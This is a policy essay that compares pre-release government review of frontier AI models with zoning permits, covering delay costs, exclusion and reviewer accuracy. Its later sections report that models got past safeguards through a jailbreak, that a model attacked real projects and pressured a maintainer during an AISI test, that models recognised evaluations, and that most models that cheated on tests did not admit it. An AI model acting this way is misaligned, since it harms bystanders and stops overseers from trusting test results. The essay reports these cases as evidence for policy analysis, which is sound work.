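Nobody sells AI models with government clearance attached, so there is no market price from which to estimate what a developer would pay to avoid a review. A cruder measure is the share of a model's time ahead of its competitors that the review would take up.

A permit delay would take up a far larger share of a frontier model's useful life than of a building's. If an apartment block stands for 50 years, the 248 extra days for a discretionary permit equal 1.4% of its life. A frontier model may lead for only a few months. The table shows how much of that lead different waits would use if a better model overtakes it 90 days after it is ready for release, and repeats the calculation for a 77-day lead.

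| Wait | Days | Share of 90 days | Share of 77 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited preview of GPT-5.6 | 13 | 14% | 17% |
| Export controls on Fable 5 | 18 | 20% | 23% |
| Limit on government access in the June order | 30 | 33% | 39% |
| Limit in the May draft of that order | 90 | 100% | All of it |

The 77-day figure comes from Anthropic, which replaced Fable 5 twice in the 153 days after its launch. Ninety days is therefore slightly generous for the second half of 2026, and a rival could overtake a model before the company replaces it. But a model keeps earning money after it loses the lead, as GPT-5.5 did, so a company that loses 14% of its time in the lead loses a smaller share of its total sales.

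The government came close to a much longer wait. The May draft allowed officials up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm. President Trump refused to sign it, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

A developer could lose more than 30 days under the signed order, because the trusted-partner stage that follows those 30 days has no set length. If that stage lasted 13 days, as the GPT-5.6 preview did, the model would reach the public after 43 days, or 48% of its 90 days.

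A review can also avoid delaying release if it runs while the developer is still finishing the model. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for a month before the preview began, Axios reported, and only the last 13 days kept ordinary customers waiting. The review still burdened the company. According to Axios, OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions while government testers worked on the model. That burden corresponds to the hassle in Soltas and Gruber's premium.

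### Planning around an unknown date

OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the launch, but not that officials would approve customers one by one. When the preview opened, the company could tell customers only that a wider release would come in the following weeks. Anthropic had even less information about timing in June, because the order against Fable had no end date.

If a review always takes 18 days, a developer that wants to launch on the first of the month can submit its model 18 days earlier and launch on time. Now suppose that half of reviews take 6 days and half take 30. The average is still 18, but a developer that has promised customers a date must submit the model 30 days ahead, which means freezing it 12 days sooner. If it submits 18 days ahead instead, it will miss the date half the time. The developer has to plan for the longest likely wait, so a cap on review time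 can help it more than a lower average.

The secrecy of the August framework adds to this cost, because a company that cannot read the rules cannot tell whether its model will need a review. By analogy with Gabriel and Kung's second column, the damage would fall mostly on decisions not yet made. A large developer will train its next model anyway, but a start-up could build a weaker model to avoid a possible review, and records of delays would not include that choice.

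### When rivals wait too

The percentages in the table assume that the model's successor does not have to wait. Suppose three developers have models ready on day 0, day 90 and day 180, each better than the last. If every model goes through a 30-day review, they come out on days 30, 120 and 210, and customers get each one a month late. No developer's lead gets shorter, since each of the first two models still leads for 90 days.

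Uneven reviews, however, change how long each company leads. If the first model waits 30 days and the second only 13, the second comes out on day 103, and the first leads for 73 days instead of 90. If the third model waits 30 days, the second leads for 107. The second company gains 17 days of leadership at the first company's expense because officials reviewed its model faster. Inconsistent review times are therefore a concern even when every release is eventually approved.

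Foreign developers don't wait for American officials to approve their releases. If the best foreign model were 90 days behind the American frontier, a 30-day review of every American release would cut the lead in publicly available models to 60 days. American companies would still have their better models internally, so their research would not necessarily slow down, but they would lose sales and the chance to learn from users.

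The form of a restriction matters as much as its length. The June directive targeted foreigners, which gave customers abroad a reason to choose a supplier whose service Washington could not cut off. The directive could not restrict the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which found the same software flaws as Fable in Anthropic's tests.

### Who goes without

Users lose only the new model's advantages over the best one they can still get. Anthropic left its other models running in June, so a programmer who lost access to Fable could go back to Claude Opus 4.8. That loss is real but much smaller than losing AI altogether.

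Price is part of the difference. Terra, the middle version of GPT-5.6, costs half as much as the comparable GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI. A business spending $10,000 a day on GPT-5.5 would have saved $5,000 a day by switching, so the 13-day preview would have cost it $65,000 in lost savings and given it little extra safety.

Cyber defenders have more to lose, because they need the strongest model to find flaws before attackers do. The June directive cut them off from Mythos 5 as well. According to Anthropic, other partners in the United States and abroad were still waiting at the end of the month, after the first American organisations had regained access. Anthropic asked for a lasting process that would give defenders "the certainty they need" about access.

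### What the time can buy

Officials' reason for the delays was a fear that foreign militaries or intelligence services could use the new models to find weaknesses in software, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). A model that finds a flaw in hospital software is useful to both the hospital and a criminal, and whoever gets it first has the advantage. If defenders get the model a month before the public, they can find and fix flaws before most attackers start looking.

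A delay helps defenders only if they have the model during the wait. Project Glasswing met that condition, and the GPT-5.6 preview met it partly, for about 20 customers. For its first two weeks, the order against Fable and Mythos took the models from defenders as well as attackers. The 30 days in the June order give officials time to study a model, but only the trusted-partner stage gives a power company time to repair anything.

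Delay can also improve safeguards. In the month before Fable's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards, but Amazon's researchers still found a way past one. During the suspension, Anthropic trained the classifier that blocks their technique. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had used the two weeks to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

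Anthropic could probably have built the same classifier with Fable still on sale, though. The suspension added only protection from the technique during that work, which by Anthropic's account was worth very little. The new classifier also raises more false alarms, so some of the disruption has lasted beyond the 18 days.

Unlike laboratory testing, a limited preview shows how a product works for real customers. OpenAI said it wanted to learn whether its safeguards stopped misuse and whether honest users could still get their work done. It planned to use their feedback to reduce unnecessary refusals before the wider launch. Twenty customers can reveal many of these at little risk. Zoning boards have no similar option, because they cannot let a few tenants try out part of a building.

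Each additional month of delay probably brings less benefit than the one before. Suppose, with invented figures, that defenders with a new model can repair half of the remaining dangerous flaws each month. They will have fixed 50% after one month, 75% after two and about 88% after three. Each month uses up a third of a 90-day lead, but the third month fixes only a quarter as many flaws as the first. A short head start for defenders is therefore easier to justify than a long one, unless the last flaws to be fixed are also the most dangerous. That could well happen, because hospitals and power companies often run old systems that are slow to update.

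The balance of costs and benefits also depends on the model. If a model can't find flaws that existing tools miss, delaying it for a month protects nobody but costs as much as delaying a dangerous one. The value of any delay therefore depends on whether reviewers can tell the two kinds of model apart.

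## Who would be shut out

Delay harms people who eventually get the model. Others might never get it because the board refused the release, the developer could not afford to apply, or officials left a customer off a list. Towns have long used building rules and refusals to keep people out, and researchers have tried to measure the effect.

### How a land rule excludes people

Exclusionary zoning is the use of land rules to keep out certain people, usually poorer ones. The rules don't have to mention them. Suppose an acre in some town costs $400,000 and the code requires an acre for each house, so every buyer pays $400,000 for land alone. If the code allowed four houses on the acre, the land would cost $100,000 per house, and if it allowed a block of 20 flats, $20,000 per flat. Under the one-acre rule, a family that can afford only a flat has to live somewhere else.

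A town can get the same result through discretion. It can allow flats only by special permit and then refuse the permits, or attach so many conditions that builders stop applying. Each refusal leaves buyers competing for existing homes, which raises prices. These harms have been known since the 1920s, and even *The Perils of Land Use Deregulation* (2025), which opposes state laws that override local zoning, doesn't dispute the main ones.

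In *The Geography of Inequality*, the political scientist Jessica Trounstine explains why residents want such rules. Besides protecting the value of their houses, as Fischel's homevoters do, they may want to stop new children from crowding a school. They may also object to households in small houses, which pay less property tax than their neighbours but use the same services. Many white residents have also believed that black and Latino neighbours would lower property values or make schools worse. Yet any owner can profit by selling to a developer of flats, so residents who want to keep newcomers out need a law that binds every owner.

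### Strict towns and who lives in them

Researchers usually compare how strict towns are using the Wharton index, which scholars built from a survey of local governments in the mid-2000s. It combines 11 components, including minimum lot sizes, the number of bodies that must approve a project, and the length of the approval process.

Gyourko, Hartley and Krimmel (2019), in *The Local Residential Land Use Regulatory Environment Across U.S. Housing Markets*, repeated the survey in more than 2,450 mostly suburban communities. The San Francisco and New York areas were the most regulated. More than 800 communities had answered both surveys, which made it possible to track changes over time. No highly regulated major market loosened its rules significantly after the housing bust of the late 2000s, and most large coastal markets became stricter. The index describes only the rules, so other studies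 are needed to estimate their effects on people.

Trounstine matched the first survey to census data for 1,286 cities. Those that were whiter than their metropolitan area in 1970 had stricter rules in 2006. A city ten percentage points whiter scored about 0.17 higher on the index, or 0.07 higher after she allowed for wealth, homeownership, population and other differences. Cities typically differ by about 0.77, so the adjusted effect is small, and it is barely statistically significant.

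In Trounstine's example from the Los Angeles area, Glendora was 13 points whiter than the area's average in 1970, and Carson was 6 points less white. By 2006 Glendora took two years to review a housing project, and Carson took about six months. The two cities scored 3.2 points apart on the index, but even Trounstine's unadjusted estimate predicts a gap of only about 0.3 for two such cities.

Trounstine's better evidence comes from lawsuits. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 lets people sue a city whose land rules keep out racial minorities, and a court can order the city to change them. Trounstine followed 4,568 cities from 1968 to 2011, 199 of which faced such suits, and compared each sued city before and after its first ruling. The white share of the population ended up about five percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. This assumes that nothing else changed in those cities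 around the time of the rulings. Cities that were already attracting more minority residents may also have attracted more lawsuits.

Trounstine also looked at 14 local ballot measures on housing in California in 2016. Support for restricting development was about 2.4 points higher in neighbourhoods where the white share was ten points higher, after she allowed for wealth and homeownership. She cautions that she can measure only the consequences, not voters' motives, which may have included worries about traffic, taxes or house prices.

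In *Do Strict Land Use Regulations Make Metropolitan Areas More Segregated by Income?*, Lens and Monkkonen (2016) studied the 95 largest metropolitan areas. They compared the mix of incomes in each neighbourhood with the mix in that metropolitan area as a whole to measure separately how segregated the rich and the poor were from everyone else. They then checked which components of the Wharton index were associated with more segregation.

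| Component of the index | Segregation of the poor | Segregation of the affluent |
|---|---|---|
| Density limits | No clear link | Higher |
| Number of bodies that must approve a project | Higher | Higher, but the link is weaker |
| Length of the approval process | No clear link | No clear link |
| State involvement in land use | Lower | Lower |
| Whole index | No clear link | No clear link |

Density limits seem to create enclaves of the rich rather than concentrations of the poor. The number of bodies that must approve a project is the component closest to a board's discretion. Each additional body was associated with an increase in segregation of the poor equal to about a tenth of the average level, while longer waits made no clear difference. An applicant who needs approval from several bodies can be refused by any one of them.

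These are correlations, and the survey covered only about a quarter of the cities in a typical metropolitan area. *The Perils of Land Use Deregulation* also challenges the result on state involvement. It argues from the history of central intervention that overriding local zoning will more often hurt poorer people than help them, partly because states tend to block local affordable housing policies.

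### The dispute over prices

Most economists think strict rules also make whole metropolitan areas more expensive. Baum-Snow and Duranton (2025), in *Housing Supply and Housing Affordability*, conclude from national data since 1980 that supply limits appear to be binding more tightly. Louie, Mondragon and Wieland (2025), in *Supply Constraints Do Not Explain House Price and Quantity Growth*, tested the standard view and rejected it.

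In the simplest version of their model, demand for housing grows in line with a city's total income and falls as prices rise. Builders add *ψ*% more homes for each 1% rise in price. If income grows by *Y*%, prices grow by *Y*/(1 + *ψ*)% and the number of homes by *ψY*/(1 + *ψ*)%. For example, if income grows by 30%, a permissive city with a *ψ* of 2 sees prices rise 10% and the number of homes 20%, while a strict city with a *ψ* of 0.5 sees prices rise 20% and homes 10%. If the rules matter, the same growth in income should raise prices more and add fewer homes in the strict city.

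The three economists sorted metropolitan areas into more and less constrained groups by four standard measures, one of them the Wharton index. From 2000 to 2020, a given rise in income went with the same growth in prices, homes and population in both groups, and a 1% rise in price went with roughly 1% more homes in each. They got similar results for rents, for the period since 1980, and for the jump in demand when remote work spread.

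*Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) estimates that real house prices grew by about 2.4% a year in San Francisco and 1% in Houston, while real income per person grew by 2.2% and 0.83%. Prices slightly outpaced income in both places. San Francisco is more expensive, but by this account its prices grew faster mainly because its residents' incomes did.

Salim Furth objected that a city's total income depends partly on its population, which depends on how many homes it allows. A city that allows few homes would turn people away and so appear to have little growth in demand. Econlib's *Never Reason from a Population Change* reports that Michael Wiebe argued the model is unidentified, meaning that the data cannot separate the effects of supply from those of demand.

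In *Response to Furth (2025)*, Louie and his co-authors argue that prices in their model's strict city would still rise more for each point of income growth, whatever happened to its population. They found the same pattern when they used income per person and population separately. Furth's other main objection is harder to dismiss, because prices did grow somewhat faster in constrained cities than income growth alone would predict. Louie and his co-authors attribute this to buyers paying for better homes and locations, and a February 2026 revision of their paper gives more weight to that explanation. When some of them later restated the argument, Erdmann attacked it in *GIGO from the San Francisco Fed* (GIGO stands for "garbage in, garbage out").

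Glaeser and Gyourko (2025) report that Miami, Tampa and Phoenix ranked first, fifth and ninth for price growth among 20 large areas between 2000 and 2024, although the most regulated markets in the Wharton survey are San Francisco and New York. These rankings fit the doubts Louie and his co-authors have about the measures, but they would also fit the standard view if building has become harder in those three cities.

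Louie and his co-authors accept that limits on building probably raise prices in particular neighbourhoods, and suggest that builders and buyers may go elsewhere in the same metropolitan area. They do not claim that building homes has no effect on prices. They also concede that the four measures might be mostly noise. That would weaken Trounstine's comparison of strict and permissive cities, which uses the Wharton index, but not her evidence from lawsuits. The case that zoning keeps people out of particular towns is therefore stronger than the case that it makes whole regions unaffordable.

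### Small developers and open weights

A permit application would cost about the same for a small AI developer as for a large one, just as a one-acre minimum lot size applies equally to every buyer. Suppose that tests, lawyers and security checks come to $5 million. That is 0.05% of annual spending for a developer that spends $10 billion a year on AI, but half the budget of a start-up with $10 million.

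A published threshold would exempt start-ups. Training a frontier model costs so much that Khan counted only about five frontier developers, and the FRONTIER Act would reserve its heaviest duties for companies that had spent at least $10 billion on AI. The companies most at risk of being shut out are those approaching the threshold, such as a sixth developer that wants to compete with those five. It might keep its next model just below the threshold, as a builder in Los Angeles had reason to stop at 49 homes because a fiftieth triggered a discretionary review.

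Thresholds based on ability are less predictable than those based on spending. A small model that specialises in finding software flaws could cross an ability threshold. Bharath Reddy points out in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the benchmark under the June 2026 order is classified, so a developer has to ask the government whether its model counts. A large company has the resources to ask every time, but a small one may avoid the field.

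Publishers of open weights cannot offer the conditions that make a risky release acceptable, such as limiting access to approved customers or monitoring use with a classifier. A board that was unsure about a model would therefore probably approve a hosted version and refuse an open one. Refusal may be right for a model that is very good at hacking, but it would also exclude people who rely on open weights because they can't send confidential data to another company or want to study how a model works.

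The August framework exempts open models, so American publishers do not face this problem now. A permit system would either keep the exemption, and so require no permit for releases that cannot be undone, or end it and probably deny permits to many open models.

### Foreigners and unlisted customers

The June ban on foreign nationals covered people with no say in American policy, including engineers who had helped build the models. They were in the same position as the future residents of a block of flats, who often can't vote in the town that refuses to permit it.

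Customers can lose access even when the model is on sale. In the GPT-5.6 preview, a company needed both a nomination from OpenAI and official approval, so it could miss out without any official considering it. A developer is likely to nominate its biggest customers and the ones it knows best. A rural hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software might never be nominated, though nobody meant to exclude them. Reddy also argues that the government's role in choosing trusted partners gives participants a competitive advantage. A security firm on the list could offer its clients a better search for flaws than a rival that was not.

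Officials have a better reason to exclude some customers than a town has to exclude poor families, because a criminal with a strong hacking model can hurt everyone else. Trounstine describes residents who make a similar argument, that the kind of people who move in affects everyone's safety and schools. Those residents were wrong to judge individuals by race or income. An AI board would make the same kind of mistake if it relied on nationality or company size instead of evidence about how a customer would use the model.

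Some of this exclusion would happen without a board. Anthropic, for example, already limits Mythos to customers it has vetted. A fair estimate of a board's effect would count only the people it shut out whom developers would otherwise have served. A board could also let some people in by requiring a developer to serve qualified hospitals that the developer had overlooked.

A threshold does much less for customers than for developers. It can limit the paperwork to about five companies, but Fable alone had hundreds of millions of potential users, and one permit refusal would affect all of them. Start-ups that build products on other companies' models are customers too, so a start-up too small to need a permit could still lose its product overnight if officials suspended the model it relied on.

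Most excluded customers could use older models instead. Their loss would be larger if refusals became common, because the companies with approved models would face less competition and could charge more. A hosted model, unlike a town with full schools, can usually take more users if the company adds computing power, so crowding is not much of a reason to limit access.

### Where refused customers would go

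A family shut out of one town usually finds a home in another. If Louie and his co-authors are right that builders and buyers move around within a metropolitan area, some of the housing refused in one place gets built elsewhere. Similarly, if the United States refused a permit for an AI model, customers could turn to foreign models.

The June suspension was too short to show whether foreign customers would leave for good. But a business that builds its product on a model needs to know it will still have access next year. Reddy thinks the new controls add a lot of uncertainty about who will get frontier models and strengthen the argument for AI sovereignty, the idea that countries should have AI that no foreign government can switch off.

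Attackers who switch to foreign models would reduce the safety benefit of a refusal. Suppose an American model would cause 100 units of harm if the board allowed it, and that after a refusal 40% of would-be attackers would switch to a foreign model three quarters as useful to them, while the rest would give up. The remaining harm would be 0.4 × 0.75 × 100, or 30 units, so the refusal would prevent 70. If 90% switched, it would prevent only about 33.

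Attackers would probably switch more readily than honest customers. A hospital may have legal or privacy reasons not to send patient records to a Chinese company, and may lack the staff to run an open model on its own computers, while a criminal has no such worries. A refusal could therefore leave defenders with an older model and attackers with a newer one, unless the board let defenders use the refused model.

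Displacement also affects a town and a country differently. When a suburb refuses a block of flats, the next town gets the traffic and the crowded schools, and the suburb's homes stay expensive. If the United States refused a model and a foreign one took its place, American companies would lose the sales and American hospitals would still face the attacks. So a national AI board would have less reason than a suburb to refuse too much, unless established companies persuaded it to keep out a new American rival.

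The United States also has more control over its developers than a town has over a builder, who can buy land across the boundary. Export controls could stop an American company from releasing a refused model abroad. Officials could also bar foreign companies from selling unapproved models to American businesses, but they could not stop people from downloading open weights that a foreign developer had already published. The shift abroad would be smallest when no foreign model was nearly as capable as the refused one, and a board would have to compare the models' abilities to find out.

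## Whether a reviewer can tell a dangerous release from a safe one

A delay protects people only if reviewers use the time to find more than a written rule would catch. Officials can already quickly apply a rule that rejects any model scoring above a limit on a hacking test. A review board is worth the extra time and money when it studies a particular release and finds a danger the rule would miss, or recognises that a model the rule would block is harmless.

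### What zoning boards notice

Researchers have studied how zoning boards decide, and how long they take, much more than whether the decisions protect neighbours from harm. The Lexington files include one case where close review helped, when the board first let a filling-station sign stand near the property line. The board then approved 21 similar signs, but only two of them shared the circumstances that justified the first. For the other 19, a rule allowing every sign would have had the same result as the hearings.

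Matthew Turner, Andrew Haughwout and Wilbert van der Klaauw (2014), in *Land Use Regulation and Welfare*, compared land prices near the borders between towns to separate what a restriction costs the owner of a lot from what it is worth to the neighbours. They concluded that stricter regulation lowered both land values and welfare, so the protection neighbours got was worth less than the restrictions cost.

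That study covers all land-use rules, and zoning boards mostly hear requests about side walls and signs, where the harm at stake might be a neighbor's kitchen losing light. Neither is much of a guide to rare disasters. A zoning board also has an easier job than an AI reviewer, because it can calculate from the drawings how long a shadow a wall will cast. Nobody can determine a model's abilities from its weights, so AI reviewers have to run the model and see what it does.

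### What testers do before a release

The main American tester is CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that checked Fable's safeguards. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions of their models with the safeguards weakened or removed, so testers can measure what a model would do for someone who got past them. Other tests leave the safeguards on and look for ways around them. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some testing can take place in classified settings.

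In a common hacking test called capture the flag, testers hide a piece of data in a simulated network and ask the model to retrieve it. The voluntary framework that the White House completed in August consists of cybersecurity assessments, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). If the framework tests only hacking, a model could pass and still help someone make a pathogen.

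Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does similar work and has usually tested models before their public release. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked the two companies not to share their new models with AISI until American officials had tested them. A second tester may catch what the first one missed. If two teams each caught half of all dangerous models, and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would catch three quarters. Real teams use similar methods and probably miss some of the same models, so the gain would be smaller.

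CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has a budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent leader, and officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has stopped publishing its reports, so outsiders can't compare its verdicts with what models did after release.

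### The evidence on the Fable jailbreak

The best-documented test of a reviewer's judgement is the dispute that took Fable 5 off the market for 18 days. The central question was how much an attacker could do with the jailbreak that Amazon researchers had reported.

*US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (James, 2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks said officials had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak and the company had refused to fix it. Officials feared that the hacking abilities of Fable and Mythos would reach "people who shouldn’t have them". A Chinese group had reportedly gained access to the model. Anthropic answered that the jailbreak wasn't serious.

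To support this, Anthropic pointed to the weaker models that had found the same vulnerabilities. It named eight that could also reproduce the single exploit in the report: five of its own, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Kimi.

This is good evidence about the contents of Amazon's report, because an attacker who wanted those results did not need Fable. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because someone would have to try the same prompts on harder targets, the kind only Mythos can break into, to learn whether they unlocked more. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its post doesn't include results from such a trial, the number of attempts each weaker model needed, or what hints, if any, it received. Hints matter because finding a flaw in a file that somebody has already singled out is much easier than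 finding it unaided in a large program.

Anthropic says the jailbreak reached only the safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block along with clearly harmful and ambiguous ones. A request to build a chain of exploits is clearly harmful, while a search for vulnerabilities is ambiguous because defenders do it too. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak gets into the margin, or sometimes a little way into the ambiguous requests. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classes every jailbreak of Fable reported by the end of June as minor. It also thinks nobody can make a model fully proof against jailbreaks, so a reviewer who insisted on that would refuse every release.

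The draft severity scale that Anthropic wrote with its partners helps explain the disagreement. The Amazon technique would score low on what it adds to existing tools, but probably much higher on ease of use, since it was little more than a request to fix flawed code. An official who cared most about ease of use and an engineer who cared most about added ability could reach opposite conclusions from the same report.

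The new classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and Anthropic considers what still gets through too vague to help an attacker. When Fable blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic did not say how many more false alarms the classifier raises.

That missing figure matters because attacks are rare among ordinary requests. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of every million coding requests are attacks, and that a classifier blocks 99% of attacks and 1% of everything else. It would block 99 attacks and 9,999 legitimate requests, so fewer than one in a hundred blocked requests would be attacks. A reviewer who saw only that it blocks 99% of attacks would think the classifier nearly perfect.

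The Commerce Department shut Fable off because its safeguards had failed, but the department's own testers at CAISI thought highly of those safeguards, if Anthropic reported their verdict correctly. A rule against all jailbreaks would have banned Fable, while a rule based on what a jailbreak adds to existing tools would probably have let it stay on sale. Reviewing the particular case revealed something a crude rule would miss, but officials seem to have done that review properly only in the two weeks after their order.

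### How sure the outside reviewers were

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents, reviewed Anthropic's models or risk reports at least five times in 2026. Its access and confidence varied between reviews.

In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk. METR would have been less confident if the model had not already spent weeks in public use without a major incident. Reviewers who must decide before release don't have that evidence. METR's evidence was also incomplete, because Anthropic discovered only in August that an early version of the model had gained access to a real outside system during a test in January.

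METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had evaluated could solve, so the tasks were too easy to set a limit. METR thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but wanted more time, tests and information to be confident. Anthropic released Mythos 5 the day METR published this assessment.

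For the update, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and ran only a few tests of its own. It relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off.

In October Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. They worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it did neither. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They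 called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Unpublished examples also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than its published evidence suggested.

METR had much wider access for its next review, including a large amount of private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers a different danger, that AI will speed up AI research faster than people can manage. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A government reviewer with ten days and a questionnaire might well have missed this possibility.

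All five reviews relied on evidence that the developer had collected, and the developer can miss things too. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests for cases where its models had reached the open internet, and found three break-ins. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had overlooked a set of records that included the January incident. Staff came across the set while gathering material for METR, so the outside review helped before METR had read anything. The company then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases as serious.

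### Tests that models recognise

A test result is useful only if the model behaves in the test as it would outside it. In July, after Mythos 5's release, AISI ran a capture-the-flag test on the model with its safeguards off and internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. For example, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI reported that no harm resulted.

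AISI replayed the scenario to find out why, and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). The model did not attack less when told that its target was a real and unconnected person. Newer Claude models did attack less, but they also stated more often that they were in a test. They may be safer, or they may be better at recognizing when they are being tested. A reviewer would want to approve the first kind of model and refuse the second, but can't tell them apart from the attack rate alone.

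Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe" in its list of limitations. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training made the models safer or only taught them to score well.

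Models can also cheat on tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that AISI gave five frontier models hacking tasks in which they could take forbidden shortcuts, and all five took them. Most did not acknowledge it when the testers asked. Cheating can make a model look better at hacking than it is, but testers who throw out suspicious runs may underestimate its ability.

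Realistic tests are harder for a model to recognise as tests, but they can be dangerous. AISI had connected Mythos 5 to the internet because a real attacker would have internet access. After the incident, AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most testing around 1 October with tighter control of internet access and live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Those precautions protect the public but may make the tests less realistic.

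### Changes after approval

Unlike a wall built under a zoning variance, a hosted model can change the week after reviewers approve it. The developer may adjust a classifier to reduce false alarms, connect the model to new tools or replace it with an update. Any of these changes could invalidate a finding that was correct when the reviewers made it.

A reviewer's finding can go out of date even if the developer changes nothing. Despite all the testing of Fable's safeguards before launch, the method that led to the June order still worked. Users also learn to get more out of a model over time, so its abilities on release day are a minimum.

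A dangerous model can also become ordinary. AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If a board refused a model because it was uniquely good at hacking, that reason could stop being true within half a year.

Some dangers arise before there is any release to review. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development. The Claude break-ins happened during testing, and a board that met only when a company wanted to launch would have heard about them months later, if at all. Zoning boards don't face this problem, because a building can't harm its neighbours while it is still being designed.

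### Open weights

Mistakes about hosted models are mostly temporary. When officials decided that they had been wrong about Fable, or at least that the problem was solved, they lifted the order and customers regained access. If officials had approved the model and then discovered that it was leading to a disaster, Anthropic could have switched it off within hours.

Wrongly approving an open-weight release is a permanent mistake, because nobody can recall copies that are already on machines around the world and can be passed on. A wrongly refused model can still be released later. Once the weights are public, the model runs without any connection to its developer, who cannot see who is misusing it, block an account or install a better safeguard. The classifiers that protect Fable are separate programs, so someone with Fable's weights could run the model without them, or retrain it to answer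 requests it had learned to refuse.

A reviewer should therefore judge an open model by what it can do with its safeguards removed. This makes the test simpler, because the reviewer doesn't have to guess how long a safeguard will hold. But testers would need to be right the first time, and METR's experience with Mythos 5 suggests that they may not even be able to tell how capable a new model is.

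### When a review is worth its cost

Whether a review pays depends on how often models are dangerous, how often reviewers notice, and what the wait costs. A review is worth doing if

*qsH* > *cT* + (1 − *q*)*fB*

The left side is the expected benefit, where *q* is the share of models that are dangerous, *s* is the chance that the review catches a dangerous one, and *H* is the harm it then avoids. The right side is the costs. Each day of delay costs *c*, and the review lasts *T* days. The last term covers safe models that reviewers wrongly block, where 1 − *q* is the share of models that are safe, *f* is the share of those that reviewers block, and *B* is the benefit lost each time.

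The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 1% of models are dangerous, a review catches half of them, and each one caught would have done $100 billion of harm. The expected benefit is 0.01 × 0.5 × $100 billion, or $500 million per review. Suppose also that delay costs $20 million a day, and that reviewers wrongly block 1% of safe models at a loss of $5 billion each. Wrongly blocking safe models therefore costs an average of 0.99 × 0.01 × $5 billion, or $49.5 million per review.

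| Length of review | Cost of delay | Cost of wrong refusals | Expected benefit | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 days | $260 million | $49.5 million | $500 million | Gain of $190.5 million |
| 18 days | $360 million | $49.5 million | $500 million | Gain of $90.5 million |
| 30 days | $600 million | $49.5 million | $500 million | Loss of $149.5 million |

A review longer than about 22 days is not worth its cost unless the extra time makes it more accurate. Extending the review from 13 to 30 days costs $340 million, so a 30-day review would have to catch 84% of dangerous models, instead of 50%, to do as well as a 13-day one.

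Even with these fairly good reviewers, about two thirds of the refused models would be safe. Of 10,000 models, 100 would be dangerous, and the review would block 50 of them along with 99 of the 9,900 safe ones. A reviewer can improve this by looking only at models that are more likely to be dangerous. If a quick hacking test picked out a group in which 3% were dangerous, the expected benefit would triple to $1.5 billion, easily more than the cost of the 30-day review.

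The formula compares a review with doing nothing, but a board also has to do better than a fixed set of tests. Suppose the tests took five days, caught 40% of dangerous models and wrongly blocked the same 1% of safe ones. They would gain $250.5 million per model, more than the 13-day review, although they would miss more dangerous models. The board would have to catch at least 56% of dangerous models to justify the eight extra days.

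The value of *H* depends on what would happen without the review. If a company could switch off a hosted model in time to prevent 80% of the harm, the review would prevent only the remaining $20 billion. Its expected benefit would fall to $100 million, and even the 13-day version would cost more than that. A company can't switch off a model once its weights are public, so for open weights the review keeps its full value unless attackers could soon get a similar model elsewhere.

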